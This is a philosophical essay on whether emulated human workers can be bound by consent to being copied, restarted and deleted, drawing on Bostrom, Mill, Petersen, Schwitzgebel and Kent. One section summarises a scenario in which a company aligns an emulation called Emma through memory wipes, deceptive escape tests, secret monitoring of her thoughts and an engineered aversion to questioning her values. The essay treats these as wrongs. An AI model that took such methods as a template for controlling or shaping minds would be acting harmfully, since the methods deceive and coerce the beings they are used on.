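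Nick Bostrom expects employers to avoid workers like her. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death", he doubts it matters much whether emulated workers are slaves or free, since at subsistence wages neither has anything left after upkeep. If regulation pushed wages higher, investors could copy people who would voluntarily give them the surplus. Death becomes casual because employers, like Shulman's controller, keep restarting workers from a file saved when they were rested. Bostrom's typical worker remembers a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech, and is "not overly troubled by thoughts of his imminent death".

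Bostrom's comparison is about how much money a worker has left to spend, but Ines's copy wants to leave. Even a poor free worker can do that, yet the firm thinks Ines's signature prevents her copy from doing so.

Such signatures might be easy to get. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one commenter claims that some people would consent to copying with minimal assurances about the copy's fate, and quite possibly with none. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. That is probably true, but the copies of people who sign so readily may also be the most likely to refuse the work. If Ines signs because she cares only about herself and regards the copy as somebody else, the copy will also care only about herself, and will regard the Ines who kept the money as somebody else.

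People who think of an emulation as themselves might be more likely to stand by their agreement after being copied. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, one respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. But that enthusiasm is for survival, so a copy who is delighted to have woken up may be especially unwilling to end an hour later.

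### The firm's case

The firm can argue that the copy is bound by the agreement because she remembers reading and understanding the terms, just as people are bound by promises they remember making the night before. She also shares Ines's reasons for agreeing. If Ines wanted the $10,000 to pay her sister's debts, the copy still wants those debts paid. On this view, the copy has only learned which of the two women she is, and she can't back out because of that any more than someone who agrees to draw straws can back out after drawing the short one.

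The firm can add that the copy would not exist without the contract. Nobody asks a child for consent before it is born, but the copy starts life with a memory of having agreed.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* goes further and suggests that the law could treat all copies of one person as a single unit, with one vote and shared responsibility for crimes, and let them govern themselves. This might be fair even if some copies dominated others, because they had all chosen it before they separated. On this view, a copy who complains that her double oppresses her is admitting that she would have done the same in the other's place.

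That may reduce our sympathy for her, but a burglar who has robbed other houses still has a right not to be robbed. Another commenter points out a problem with letting copies settle such things in advance. A person might arrange, before copying herself, that one copy will suffer abuse and another will benefit. The arrangement works only if the abused copy can't appeal to a law against abuse, but then the law fails to protect the people who most need it.

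### The copy's case

The copy's first complaint is that she does the work and loses everything that would have come after it, while Ines gives up an afternoon at the scanner and keeps the fee. If the two are different people, the comparison with drawing straws fails, because Ines could never have drawn the short one.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper on whom to upload first, ask whether an emulation must fulfil a contract "that it had no part in signing", and whether researchers may ethically terminate an emulation that no longer sees the value of the work. They leave both questions open. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, gives a reason to answer no to the first. An airline passenger chooses to trust other people with her life, but an emulation can't accept or reject its own creation beforehand, so whoever creates it makes it dependent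 on others without its consent.

If the copy is a different person, Ines has sold somebody else's labour and life. An agent or guardian can sign for another adult, but only with authority, and a guardian is supposed to act for that adult's benefit. The 1956 convention on slavery condemns a comparable bargain. It treats as similar to slavery any practice in which a woman is given in marriage, without the right to refuse, in return for a payment to her family.

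The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested the argument from existence in 1982. He imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to have a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the deal, and its life may still be worth living, but most people think the couple have done something terrible.

In a case Chomanski uses, which involves no payment, a genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow up on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device in the child's body that can alter its personality or kill it. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but accepting would be wrong if people there enjoy cruelty, even though the embryo will otherwise never have a life. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create someone so vulnerable depends largely on what others can be expected to do with their power over her. Ines's contract already provides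 for the firm to delete the copy after an hour.

### If both women are the one who signed

The argument about signing for someone else assumes that the copy is someone else. *Replication Ethics* (2017) cautions that even a conscious emulation need not be the person whose brain it came from, in the way that we are the same person from one second to the next. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some supporters of emulation think that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that terminating it is death. But if Parfit is right that what matters in survival can branch, the original and the copy both continue the woman who signed. The copy then can't say that a stranger made the promise, because she made it in the same sense that the original did.

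That helps the firm less than it seems to, because if the firm treats the copy as Ines when it assigns work, it must also recognize the copy's claim to the $10,000 fee. The original is entitled to money Ines earned before the scan because she continues the person who earned it, and the copy continues that person too. Split equally among the original and a thousand copies, the fee comes to $9.99 each.

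The firm could answer that Ines was free to decide which of her futures got the money. People often trade one part of their lives for another, as when they work overtime to pay for a holiday. But the person who works the overtime also takes the holiday, while no copy of Ines will ever spend the fee. If Ines had reason to expect every one of these futures, her agreement was more like drawing straws when 1,000 of the 1,001 were short. Adults may take bad odds, but even a court that enforces gambling debts would not enforce a bet in which the loser forfeits her life.

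So the contract fails either way. If the copy is someone else, Ines had no right to sign for her. If the copy is Ines, the firm is asking a court to enforce a contract in which she gave up her own liberty and life, and people have long argued that courts should not enforce such contracts.

### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should leave adults free to make choices that affect mainly themselves, but that the law should not enforce a person's sale of himself into slavery. Society respects a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all later use of it. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that someone "should be free not to be free".

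The copy is deleted after an hour of checking insurance claims, so the contract uses up the copy's whole future without taking any of the original's. An hour seems a long way from lifelong slavery, and courts hold soldiers to years of service, but a soldier who enlists for five years can expect to be free afterwards. If the copy were not deleted, the hour would be an unpleasant temporary job, and Mill's argument would have much less force against it.

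Mill's argument has had several well-known replies, and they apply to the copy in different ways:

| Reply | The idea | What follows for Ines's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Nozick, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) | A free system would let people sell themselves into slavery | The contract could bind her if she is Ines, but not if she is someone else |
| Gerald Dworkin, "Paternalism" (1972) | Mill's exception accepts some paternalism, where it preserves a person's wider freedom | The law might also have to protect copies who are content to end |
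| Joel Feinberg, *Harm to Self* (1986) | People may have a right to give up their liberty, but officials can rarely be sure the choice was voluntary | Ines couldn't know how she would feel on waking as the copy |
| Murray Rothbard, *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) | People can transfer property but not their will, so they can't transfer lifelong obedience | The firm can't own her obedience, though it may be owed its money back |

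Of the four replies, only Nozick's would let the firm force her to work, and only if she and Ines are the same person. Dworkin's reading shows a drawback of relying on Mill, since a law meant to preserve every copy's future choices would override a copy who sincerely regards her deletion as no worse than forgetting an hour.

Rothbard's answer fits the refusal best, and ordinary contract law reaches a similar result. Common-law courts will make an employee who breaks her contract pay damages, but they generally won't order her to do the work. On this approach, the firm could recover $10 from Ines, the original, for every copy who refuses, and nobody would have to force the copy to work. It is reasonable to make Ines repay the money because she signed the contract and received the payment, but her signature shouldn't oblige a copy to work the hour.

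### Consent that people can take back

Mill thought that almost all agreements, except those about money, should allow some way out, although someone who backs out may owe something to people who relied on the promise. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human subjects, is firmer. It gives volunteers the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Feygin and colleagues place uploading research under the Declaration, and arguably also research on the resulting emulation. The firm's insurance work isn't research, but the reason for the rule still applies, because a volunteer may learn what she has agreed to only after it starts, and the copy learns this when she wakes.

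The original may also want to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues worry about a donor who regrets being uploaded but can't have the emulation turned off because ethical rules protect it. They recommend a long period of training before the scan, partly so that doubtful volunteers drop out. If Ines changes her mind a year later, she should be able to stop the firm from starting more copies. But her regret is no reason to end the copies already running, which have lives of their own.

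Ines may also die while the firm is still using her file, which would end her power to withdraw and leave no original to object. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), which discusses AI re-creations of the dead, describes a similar case. Michael Bommer authorised a digital representation of himself, and after his death its operation depended on his spouse, the company that provided it and models that could change.

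*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), on digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks whether people can revoke consent to being duplicated, or whether duplication is like slavery, to which nobody can truly consent. The comparison with slavery seems too strong for copying itself, since Ines could reasonably agree to be copied if every copy were free to leave and had enough money to live on. But she can't consent to servitude on a copy's behalf.

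### A refusal that the firm can erase

When someone withdraws consent, others have to stop doing what she objected to, and everyone involved remembers that she objected. The firm can avoid both consequences by deleting the copy who refused and starting another from the file it saved just after the scan. The new copy has never refused anything, so the firm can truthfully say that she agreed and hasn't changed her mind.

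She will probably refuse as well, so the firm varies its approach until a copy agrees, much as the firms in "Lena" found their lies. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a copy who agrees. The chance of at least one yes in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that a copy agrees | Attempts for an even chance of one yes | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time for the 95%, at five minutes each on one machine |
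|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 70 minutes |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | About 5 hours |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | About 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | About 10 days |

If the firm starts all thousand workers from the copy who agrees, each can say that she consented after waking. But they all inherited a single answer, which the firm may have selected after dozens of other copies refused. A drug company would be doing much the same if it repeated a failed trial 59 times and published only the one success.

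Existing ideas of consent don't deal well with a volunteer who agrees before being copied. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models played the delegates at conventions that drafted constitutions for a community of AI agents. Rules about consent to modification appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions, and 13 of the 627 clauses dealt with restoring earlier states. One clause banned forcibly resetting an agent without its consent, except as an audited last resort. But no clause addressed whether consent given before a reset or a split still binds whoever exists afterwards. Ricaud and Galushko explain that this gap matters because the human law of consent presupposes that the person who consents survives what she authorised.

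Ines's firm could also argue that it had obeyed the ban on resets, because it ended one copy and started another without resetting anyone. A rule that protected her copies would have to apply to the file. For example, once a copy had refused a job, the firm might be barred from starting another from the same file for that job until somebody independent had heard why she refused. But a copy who refused only because she was having a bad morning could then delay hundreds of others who wouldn't have minded the work.

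### Asking, stopping and paying

Asking each copy after she wakes gives her her first chance to decide for herself. Her choice is free only if she can refuse and go on living. If the firm will delete her immediately if she refuses and in an hour if she agrees, she may agree just to get the hour.

That would be expensive. At the earlier price of $1 for an hour of hardware, 50 subjective years cost $438,000. If one copy in 20 refused, supporting her would add about $23,000 to the cost of every hour that the other 19 worked. If one in 100,000 refused, it would add $4.38. A firm that had to keep refusers alive would therefore look for volunteers whose copies almost never refused. Without that duty, asking copies for consent doesn't protect them, because the firm can keep restarting and asking until one says yes.

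A right to stop does more for the copy who uses it. Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" through which emulations could choose oblivion if their lives became worse than death. Ines's copy needs to be able to leave the work and go on living. Chomanski proposes that emulations should be able to switch between competing companies that protect them, or choose which country to be citizens of. If an outside authority enforced such a right, the copy could leave the firm, and she would stay free even if the firm restarted the file. But the firm would still have the file and could start another copy. To protect later copies too, the right would have to let a copy who leaves take the file away from the firm.

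Paying the copies directly would end the arrangement in which one woman works and another collects the fee. But $10 is little use to someone with an hour to live unless she is allowed to spend it on more time. At $1 an hour it would buy her ten more hours, so she would also need a right to keep running for the payment to do much good. The firm would still owe a copy her money after erasing her memory and restarting her. If it owed each copy $10 on waking, whatever she answered, 59 attempts to get a yes would cost it $590. That wouldn't stop the firm, because $590 spread over a thousand hours of work is only 59 cents an hour.

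Chomanski expects emulations with incomes to attract companies that sell protection, since every mistreated emulation would be a possible customer. But a copy with ten dollars, an hour to live and no memory of the last company she hired would be a poor customer. Chomanski also notes that people could arrange protection before the scan if emulation preserved personal identity. Ines could do this even if she regarded her copies as other people. She could give a guardian a key needed to start the file. The guardian would record every start and speak to every copy who refuses, and would still remember those refusals after the firm restarted the copy.

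A dishonest firm could bribe the guardian or run a pirated file in secret, though Chomanski suggests that protection companies might detect hidden laboratories by their energy use. A more basic weakness is that Ines has to care enough about her copies to hire a guardian. The egoist who signs without asking what will happen to her copies has no reason to hire one, so they would have a guardian only if the law required it.

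## The emulation made or chosen to want to serve

Ines's firm has to keep restarting her file until a copy agrees to check claims. It would rather have a worker who wants to say yes every time, and there are three ways it could get such a worker.

It could choose an original who already likes the work, such as Tomas, a retired insurance clerk who misses checking claims and would happily do it for nothing. It could train copies of Ines and keep only those who come to enjoy the job. Or it could alter the software that runs her until she wants to check claims.

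Caplan's forecast of docile workers relies on choosing them, which is also the easiest method if people like Tomas exist. Training could work even if only one copy in 50 came to enjoy the job, because the firm could delete the other 49. Altering is much harder, because nobody knows how a brain stores a wish to check claims, so engineers would have to find out by trial and error. Whichever method the firm used, it would probably run loyalty tests like Shulman's before trusting the worker. But if the worker sincerely wants to serve, it isn't obvious that anyone has enslaved her.

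### Petersen's defence of willing servants

The philosopher Steve Petersen gave an influential defence of creating such workers in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He agrees that a robot with a mind like ours would be a person, and that enslaving any person is wrong. But he thinks slavery involves forcing someone to work against her will, and that engineers could design a robot that loves clean laundry as much as people love food. Likewise, he thinks that throwing a stick for a retriever, which people bred to fetch, does the dog no wrong, and he doubts that this would change if the dog were much cleverer and still loved fetching.

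Many people would answer that breeding humans to love laundry, like the low castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would be monstrous. Petersen shares the feeling but finds it hard to justify. Kant forbade using a person merely as a means, but the robot pursues its own ends while it serves ours. A life of laundry may be a poor one, but it isn't clear who has lost anything. *Designing People to Serve* imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order. Pressing the sculptor button instead of the laundry button would have made somebody else, so the laundry lover can't complain of missing a sculptor's life. Petersen had also argued in 2007 that if adding a contented but limited life makes the world worse, then each dolphin's birth makes it a little worse too.

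This is the same puzzle as Kavka's slave child, and Petersen recognizes that such reasoning can excuse a lot. By similar reasoning, he notes, the miller's daughter did no wrong when she promised her first child to Rumpelstiltskin, because the child would never have existed without the promise. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that his own view is "ethically fishy", and warns that anyone able to build robot servants would have a strong incentive to find their servitude acceptable.

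Petersen's idea of slavery depends on what the worker wants. The 1926 treaty defines slavery by whether someone exercises an owner's powers over a person, and doesn't mention that person's wishes. A household slave who was fond of the family and never wished to leave was still a slave, because the family could sell her. Petersen largely avoids the conflict, since he is inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. Customers would pay to have a robot created, much as parents pay an obstetrician, and the robot could leave if it changed its mind. He says that forcing it to keep doing laundry after that would be slavery. So his defence covers a much freer servant than the firm has in mind, since a Tomas who can leave whenever he likes is close to being an ordinary employee.

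### Servants who value themselves

Even a servant who is free to leave might have been built never to think of leaving. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that an AI with the moral standing of a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it. They worry particularly about "cheerfully suicidal" servants, whose cheerfulness would make it easy to believe that nothing was wrong. One of their examples, quoted by Bradley and Saad (2025) in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, is Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that takes intense pleasure in plunging into the sun to gather data. Sun Probe knows that its makers gave it this desire and approves of their choice.

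Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, imagines a being with a human mind that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. He thinks such a being fails to see what its own life is worth, and that respecting everyone except one person is arbitrary even when that person is oneself. He concedes that this argument won't persuade a classical utilitarian, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering.

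Schwitzgebel criticizes learned servility on the same grounds, as when women in very sexist societies put men's interests far above their own. Philosophers call such a wish an adaptive preference, because the person has come to want what her circumstances allow. Jon Elster's well-known example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox at least deceives himself, whereas a controller who engineers a worker's willingness decides what she will want and then profits from it.

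The argument from self-respect doesn't apply to someone who likes humble work. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys the job and has never sought promotion. Tomas could be like him. Nor does the argument clearly apply to a worker who accepts deletion after an hour because she thinks of it as forgetting an hour. She may value her life highly but not believe that she is losing it. A controller who wanted to avoid the charge of making servile people might therefore change a worker's beliefs about survival instead of her self-respect, which would be just as convenient for the controller.

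Schwitzgebel and Garza also hold that a human employee's choice of a humble job means something because she had a long childhood in which to try out values and reject some. They want artificial people to have a similar period. An unaltered emulation remembers growing up, so on this point she is better placed than a new robot.

### A person with projects of her own

In every other respect, an emulation is a harder case for Petersen. He defends only servants designed "from scratch". He thinks it is uncontroversially wrong to give someone who already exists servile desires that she would have rejected, and every emulation begins as a copy of an existing person. Suppose Ines was halfway through a degree at evening classes. If the engineers replace her interest in it with a love of insurance claims, they take away something she cared about, whereas the laundry robot never cared about anything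 but laundry.

The firm can reply that nobody was awake when it edited the file, that the first copy to wake already loved claims work, and that the original Ines is still at home studying. Petersen considers a similar case, in which a programmer could turn a robot body into either a sculptor or a launderer. He denies that choosing laundry harms anyone, because the unprogrammed body is not yet a person. But Ines's file already contained her memories and plans. If the firm had started it unedited, the copy would have woken up caring about her degree. If copies continue the person who was scanned, the edited copy, unlike the laundry robot, can say that she herself would have had a better life if the firm had not edited her file.

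The firm might try to escape this by removing so much that the result no longer continues Ines. People with severe amnesia often keep their skills, so a file without her memories and aims might still check claims well. That would be much closer to Petersen's case. If Ines had agreed to the removal and nobody ran the complete file, the procedure might resemble donating an organ, though Schwitzgebel's objection to making servile people would still apply.

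Choosing Tomas doesn't deprive him of anything, because he already liked claims work when the firm found him. Training is harder to judge. Ordinary jobs also change what people care about, often for the better, but ordinary employers don't delete the trainees whose priorities stay the same.

### What it would take to make Emma willing

Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match human ones. Bradley and Saad ask whether anyone could align a system that deserves moral consideration without mistreating it. Their two test cases are an advanced successor to today's AI models and a whole-brain emulation called Emma.

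In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs millions of subjective years of adjustment before she can think coherently. The company then puts her through staged temptations. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Like Shulman's controller, it keeps returning her to the states in which she works best. By the end, her values feel authentic to her, and the company has given her an aversion to reflecting on them. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years of clock time.

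Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. They also consider ways of reducing most of them, usually with little confidence.

| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | What might reduce it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Waiting until there is a plan for treating her well | Rival companies may not wait |
| Destruction | Deletes one version of her after another | Saving backups | It creates more people to wrong, and the company may delete the backups later |
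| Suffering | Attaches fear and stress to unwanted thoughts, and stages bereavements | Blocking brain states that match human pain | Many of her states may match nothing in a human brain |
| Deception | Lets her think she has escaped, to see what she does | Nothing specific | A test that she knows about reveals much less |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its aims | Nothing specific | The available ways of shaping her goals are manipulative |
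| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts and behaviour in secret | Her consent | The company shaped the mind that would consent |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour and pays her nothing | Fair pay | She can't look for other work or easily get at the money |
| Confinement | Keeps her in sealed virtual worlds | More freedom inside them | Imprisoning an innocent person is wrong even in a pleasant prison |
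| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including her ability to change her values | Limiting only what safety requires, and lifting the limits later | Delay is still a loss, and lifting the limits may be dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Leaves her with no vote, property or power to make contracts | A welfare officer inside the company | The officer can't change the laws outside it |

They add that there may be further wrongs that nobody has thought of, including harms that humans can't undergo or even imagine. This is less of a worry for a faithful copy of Ines, whose suffering would be human.

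A critic could say that most of the list no longer applies if Emma wants everything that happens to her. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could write her values in from the start, so the company has to make her willing by the same process that wrongs her. She can't consent to that process either, because it has to happen before she is willing. Ines could have agreed before the scan, although her signature wouldn't settle whether a copy had consented. But making Ines willing would involve more brainwashing, because she begins with a full set of beliefs and desires, while Emma, a blend of thousands of people, begins with hardly any.

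The company might also try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Giving the final version pleasure also wouldn't benefit the earlier versions that the company deleted.

They think a worldwide pause on such systems may be unrealistic and tentatively suggest four milder policies. Governments could ban designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities, pay for research on which systems have interests, give legal protection to those that may have them, and tax mistreatment. The tax would be proportional to

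m × h,

where m is how strongly a system shows signs of moral standing and h is how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that standing. For an emulation, m would be close to its maximum, so the bill would depend almost entirely on h. The tax office would then have to decide whether restarting a contented man every hour counts as mistreatment, which is the question the firm would most like to avoid.

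### Would she endorse the wish if she knew how it arose?

Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that designing servants like Petersen's would violate their autonomy. Chomanski had already argued in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that making obedient artificial people is unethical, and Schwitzgebel summarises his objection as a complaint about manipulation. Two tests make autonomy more precise for an emulation. One is whether she would endorse her wish to serve if she knew how it arose, which is close to a condition the philosopher John Christman has proposed. The other is whether she could act on a change of mind.

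Tomas probably passes the first test. He knows that he came to like claims work over thirty years of doing it, and he doesn't regret that. He might feel differently if he learned that the firm picked him from ten thousand applicants because he seemed the least likely to complain, but that concerns the firm's motives, not where his wish came from.

Suppose the firm trained the copy of Ines with interesting claims and a patient teacher, and she came to enjoy the work as an apprentice might. She could learn how she was trained and selected and still approve of her wish, but she might not approve of the deletion of the 49 copies who had the same lessons and stayed bored. Selection removes the people who lack the wish rather than giving it to them, so the survivor can pass the test even though the method was terrible for the others. If the firm trained her with fear, as OpenMind trains Emma, she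 is much less likely to pass.

Asking the altered copy whether she approves settles very little, because engineers who can make her want to serve may also be able to make her approve of wanting it. Sun Probe, for example, knows how it came to want its mission and is delighted. A newly designed mind like this would have no earlier self to consult, but an emulated person does. Somebody can start the file from before the change, show that copy exactly what the engineers propose, and ask her.

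Her answer could be wrong. A heavy drinker may dread sobriety and later be glad of it. But the values at stake are hers, so if she is horrified, the altered copy's enthusiasm doesn't justify going ahead. She might also say yes. Someone who has to check claims for a living might be grateful for a way to enjoy it, as long as she could reverse the change. Alteration could then pass the first test, provided someone other than the firm asked her.

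### Could she act on a change of mind?

To pass the second test, a worker must be able to have second thoughts and act on them. Petersen accepts that any real person can reconsider her desires. He says Gandhi could reason his way out of eating, and a laundry robot might likewise give up laundry, though good design could make this very rare. OpenMind goes further by making Emma averse to examining her own values. An engineer could alter Ines in the same way, and a trainer could punish her doubts until she stopped having them.

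Nothing in Tomas's mind stops him from reconsidering, but that won't help him if the firm holds his file and he has no other computer to run on. So even the most innocent way of finding a willing worker can end in slavery. The 1926 definition would cover him as soon as the firm used its power to sell or delete him, however much he liked the job.

Frequent restarts make the second test almost impossible to pass. Suppose Tomas would get tired of claims after about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. If the firm restarts him every hour from a cheerful Monday morning, no copy gets close to that point. A thousand machines running all year would give the firm 8.76 million hours of his work. The firm could truthfully advertise that he had worked 8,760 times as long as it would normally take him to get bored, and that he still loved the job. But this wouldn't show how firmly he holds the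 wish, because each copy would have worked for only an hour.

The firm replaces any copy of Tomas within the hour if he changes his mind. It never makes an unwilling copy work, so it could claim to respect Petersen's rule against forcing a servant who no longer wants to serve. But the rule matters because it lets a person give up the purpose he was made for and do something else, which no copy of Tomas gets to do.

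The firm could present restarts as a protection. Bradley and Saad worry that someone who consents now may not consent later, after her mind has changed. Restarts give Tomas's mind no time to change, so every copy is as willing as the last. This argument is fair as far as boredom is concerned. A man who would hate a year of gardening can still enjoy an hour of it without being deceived, and a fresh copy's pleasure in the work is just as real.

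An emulation's willingness to serve is a bad argument for restarting him every hour if he would have changed his mind for a reason. Suppose a copy who ran for six months noticed that the firm's rules made him reject valid claims from sick people, and refused to go on. Every other copy would then have a reason to stop too, and would probably agree if he knew. An hour may be too short for any of them to see the pattern. To give them a chance to act on it, the firm would have to let at least one copy work without restarts and tell each new copy, on waking, what that copy had learned.

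## A thousand runs of one saved state, and the ending of each

Tomas likes checking claims, so an hour of it is at least pleasant for him. Suppose the firm instead has him sort photographs of fatal accidents for an hour, which he hates, and runs that hour a thousand times from one saved state on a thousand separate machines. Every copy gets the same photographs in the same order and the same random numbers from the software, so all thousand think the same thoughts and feel the same distress. The firm then deletes them. It isn't obvious whether this amounts to a thousand hours of distress or one.

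### One hour or a thousand

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the two answers Duplication and Unification. Under Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences that feel exactly alike, while under Unification they have only one experience between them. He defends Duplication, mainly by working out what would follow if it were false.

If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so pain is no reason against making the copy. After putting Tomas through the hour once, the firm could then repeat it 999 times without hurting anyone. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes would somewhere produce every possible state of a human brain. Every possible pain would then already exist, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

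Unification would also make observations useless as evidence in an infinite universe. Suppose one astronomer measures the background temperature of space as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, while elsewhere a few unlucky astronomers misread it as 3.1. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if it is right, vastly more astronomers see 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences merge into one, that difference disappears, since there are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing one reading as the other.

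An unwelcome conclusion may still be true, but Bostrom thinks Unification's implications for ethics and evidence are a fair test of it, because they give the question part of its meaning. He admits that a defender of Unification might find another way to avoid them. His simpler argument seems stronger. Under Unification, whether Tomas feels anything at half past ten could depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy was in the same state a million years ago. Likewise, if the firm ran his hour on Monday and repeated it exactly on Tuesday, the second run would add no distress, even though the same machine was doing the same things.

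The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without ever having jumped across the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is at most a puzzle about who you are, because at every moment two working brains are on the table, each with an experience.

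Bostrom leaves aside the separate question of how many people the firm has harmed. If each copy is a different person, a thousand people each had a bad hour. If they are all Tomas, one man had a thousand bad hours. Even then, this differs from six weeks of continuous distress, because no copy remembers more than one of those hours, so exhaustion and dread don't build up.

### Telling two runs from one

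A copper wire carrying a signal can equally well be counted as two thinner wires lying side by side. If a computer made of such wires runs Tomas, it is hard to say why it runs him once rather than twice, or why a computer with thicker wires doesn't hold more of him. This is the best reason to doubt Duplication, and *Replication Ethics* uses it to support Unification.

Bostrom answers by imagining the wire split lengthwise in stages. First, someone pictures a line along the middle, which changes nothing. Next, they slide a thin sheet of insulation in along the line, and finally they move the two halves far apart. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins with the insulation. Before that, if something blocked the upper half, the current would flow through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could respond independently to different inputs. On this view, two runs are two experiences if each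 could have gone differently by itself, even if neither did.

A firm worried about hardware faults could buy a computer that performs each elementary operation three times and takes a majority vote before going on. By Bostrom's reasoning, that computer runs Tomas once, because a single operation is far too simple to support an experience and the three results are combined after each one. Running the whole hour on three separate machines and comparing the reports at the end would catch the same faults, but it would put three copies of Tomas through an hour of distress instead of one.

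Bostrom imagines a computer whose parts each give the right output with a probability of, say, 99%, and which by luck runs a whole mind without a mistake. There is an experience if the parts are perfectly reliable and none if they are purely random, but he finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the parts become less reliable, so a machine could hold 0.85 of an experience. If that experience were a pain, it would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two do.

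If this is right, it weakens the argument that a person whose neurons a surgeon replaces with chips must stay conscious. Her experience could shrink in quantity while every colour stayed as vivid as before, and her reports would still be accurate. But the firm couldn't practically reduce distress by buying cheap, unreliable chips. Parts that are right 99% of the time have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting even a thousand operations right in a row, and an hour of thought would take far more operations than that.

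### When the copies see different things

Suppose the thousand copies see the same photographs for the first minute and different ones after that. Under Duplication there are still a thousand hours of distress. Under Unification the shared minute counts once and the other 59 minutes count a thousand times. If n copies run for a time L and their experiences are identical for a time t at the start, the total is

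t + n(L − t),

which here comes to 59,001 minutes, or about 983 hours.

| What the copies see | Distress if every run counts | Distress if identical stretches count once |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs for the whole hour | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| The same for 30 minutes, then different ones | 1,000 hours | 500.5 hours |
| The same for one minute, then different ones | 1,000 hours | About 983 hours |
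| Different photographs from the start | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

An employer has almost no reason to pay for the runs in the top row. Copies with identical inputs and identical random numbers write identical reports, so the firm needs only one. It would start a thousand copies to sort a thousand different folders, and in that case both views give nearly the same answer. Exact repetition would mostly tempt people who want the experience itself to happen, such as someone who is as spiteful as the police officer in "White Christmas" and thinks that a thousand identical punishments are worse than one.

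### A thousand Alices or a thousand people

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent considers repeating good lives rather than bad hours. Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has left her brain intact, as are N − 1 other equally admirable people. Technicians can either scan Alice and run the rest of her life N times, with exactly the same events each time, or scan everyone and run N different lives. The emulations live in a sealed computer with a rich simulated world. Nobody outside watches them or gains anything from them, so the only reason to run them is that their lives are worth living.

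Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another, so long as no catastrophe interrupts the series. Choosing between Alice and the others is harder. If each life has value V and values add up, both plans are worth NV, but running Alice N times takes only one scan, so anyone who reasons this way should let the others die.

Kent describes two intuitions against that plan. The stronger, "replication futility", is that running Alice's life again adds nothing. The weaker, "replication inferiority", is that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different people. Kent points out that the weaker claim can't be defended by saying that extra copies of a good thing are worth less and less. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we have already eaten ten, but nobody outside meets any of the Alices, and no Alice remembers an earlier run. He still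 finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. If somebody promised him an extra year of life as an emulation and then offered to repeat the year exactly, he would feel little extra gratitude.

He also mentions fairness, which is the clearest reason to scan everybody. Giving Alice N lives and other dying people none is unjust, even if every repeat is worth as much to her as the first.

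Kent finds a hint of replication futility in Parfit, who thought that splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years lived. But Parfit was considering what a person should hope for before the split, and the answer to that needn't settle how much the resulting lives are worth in total, which Kent doesn't claim to settle either.

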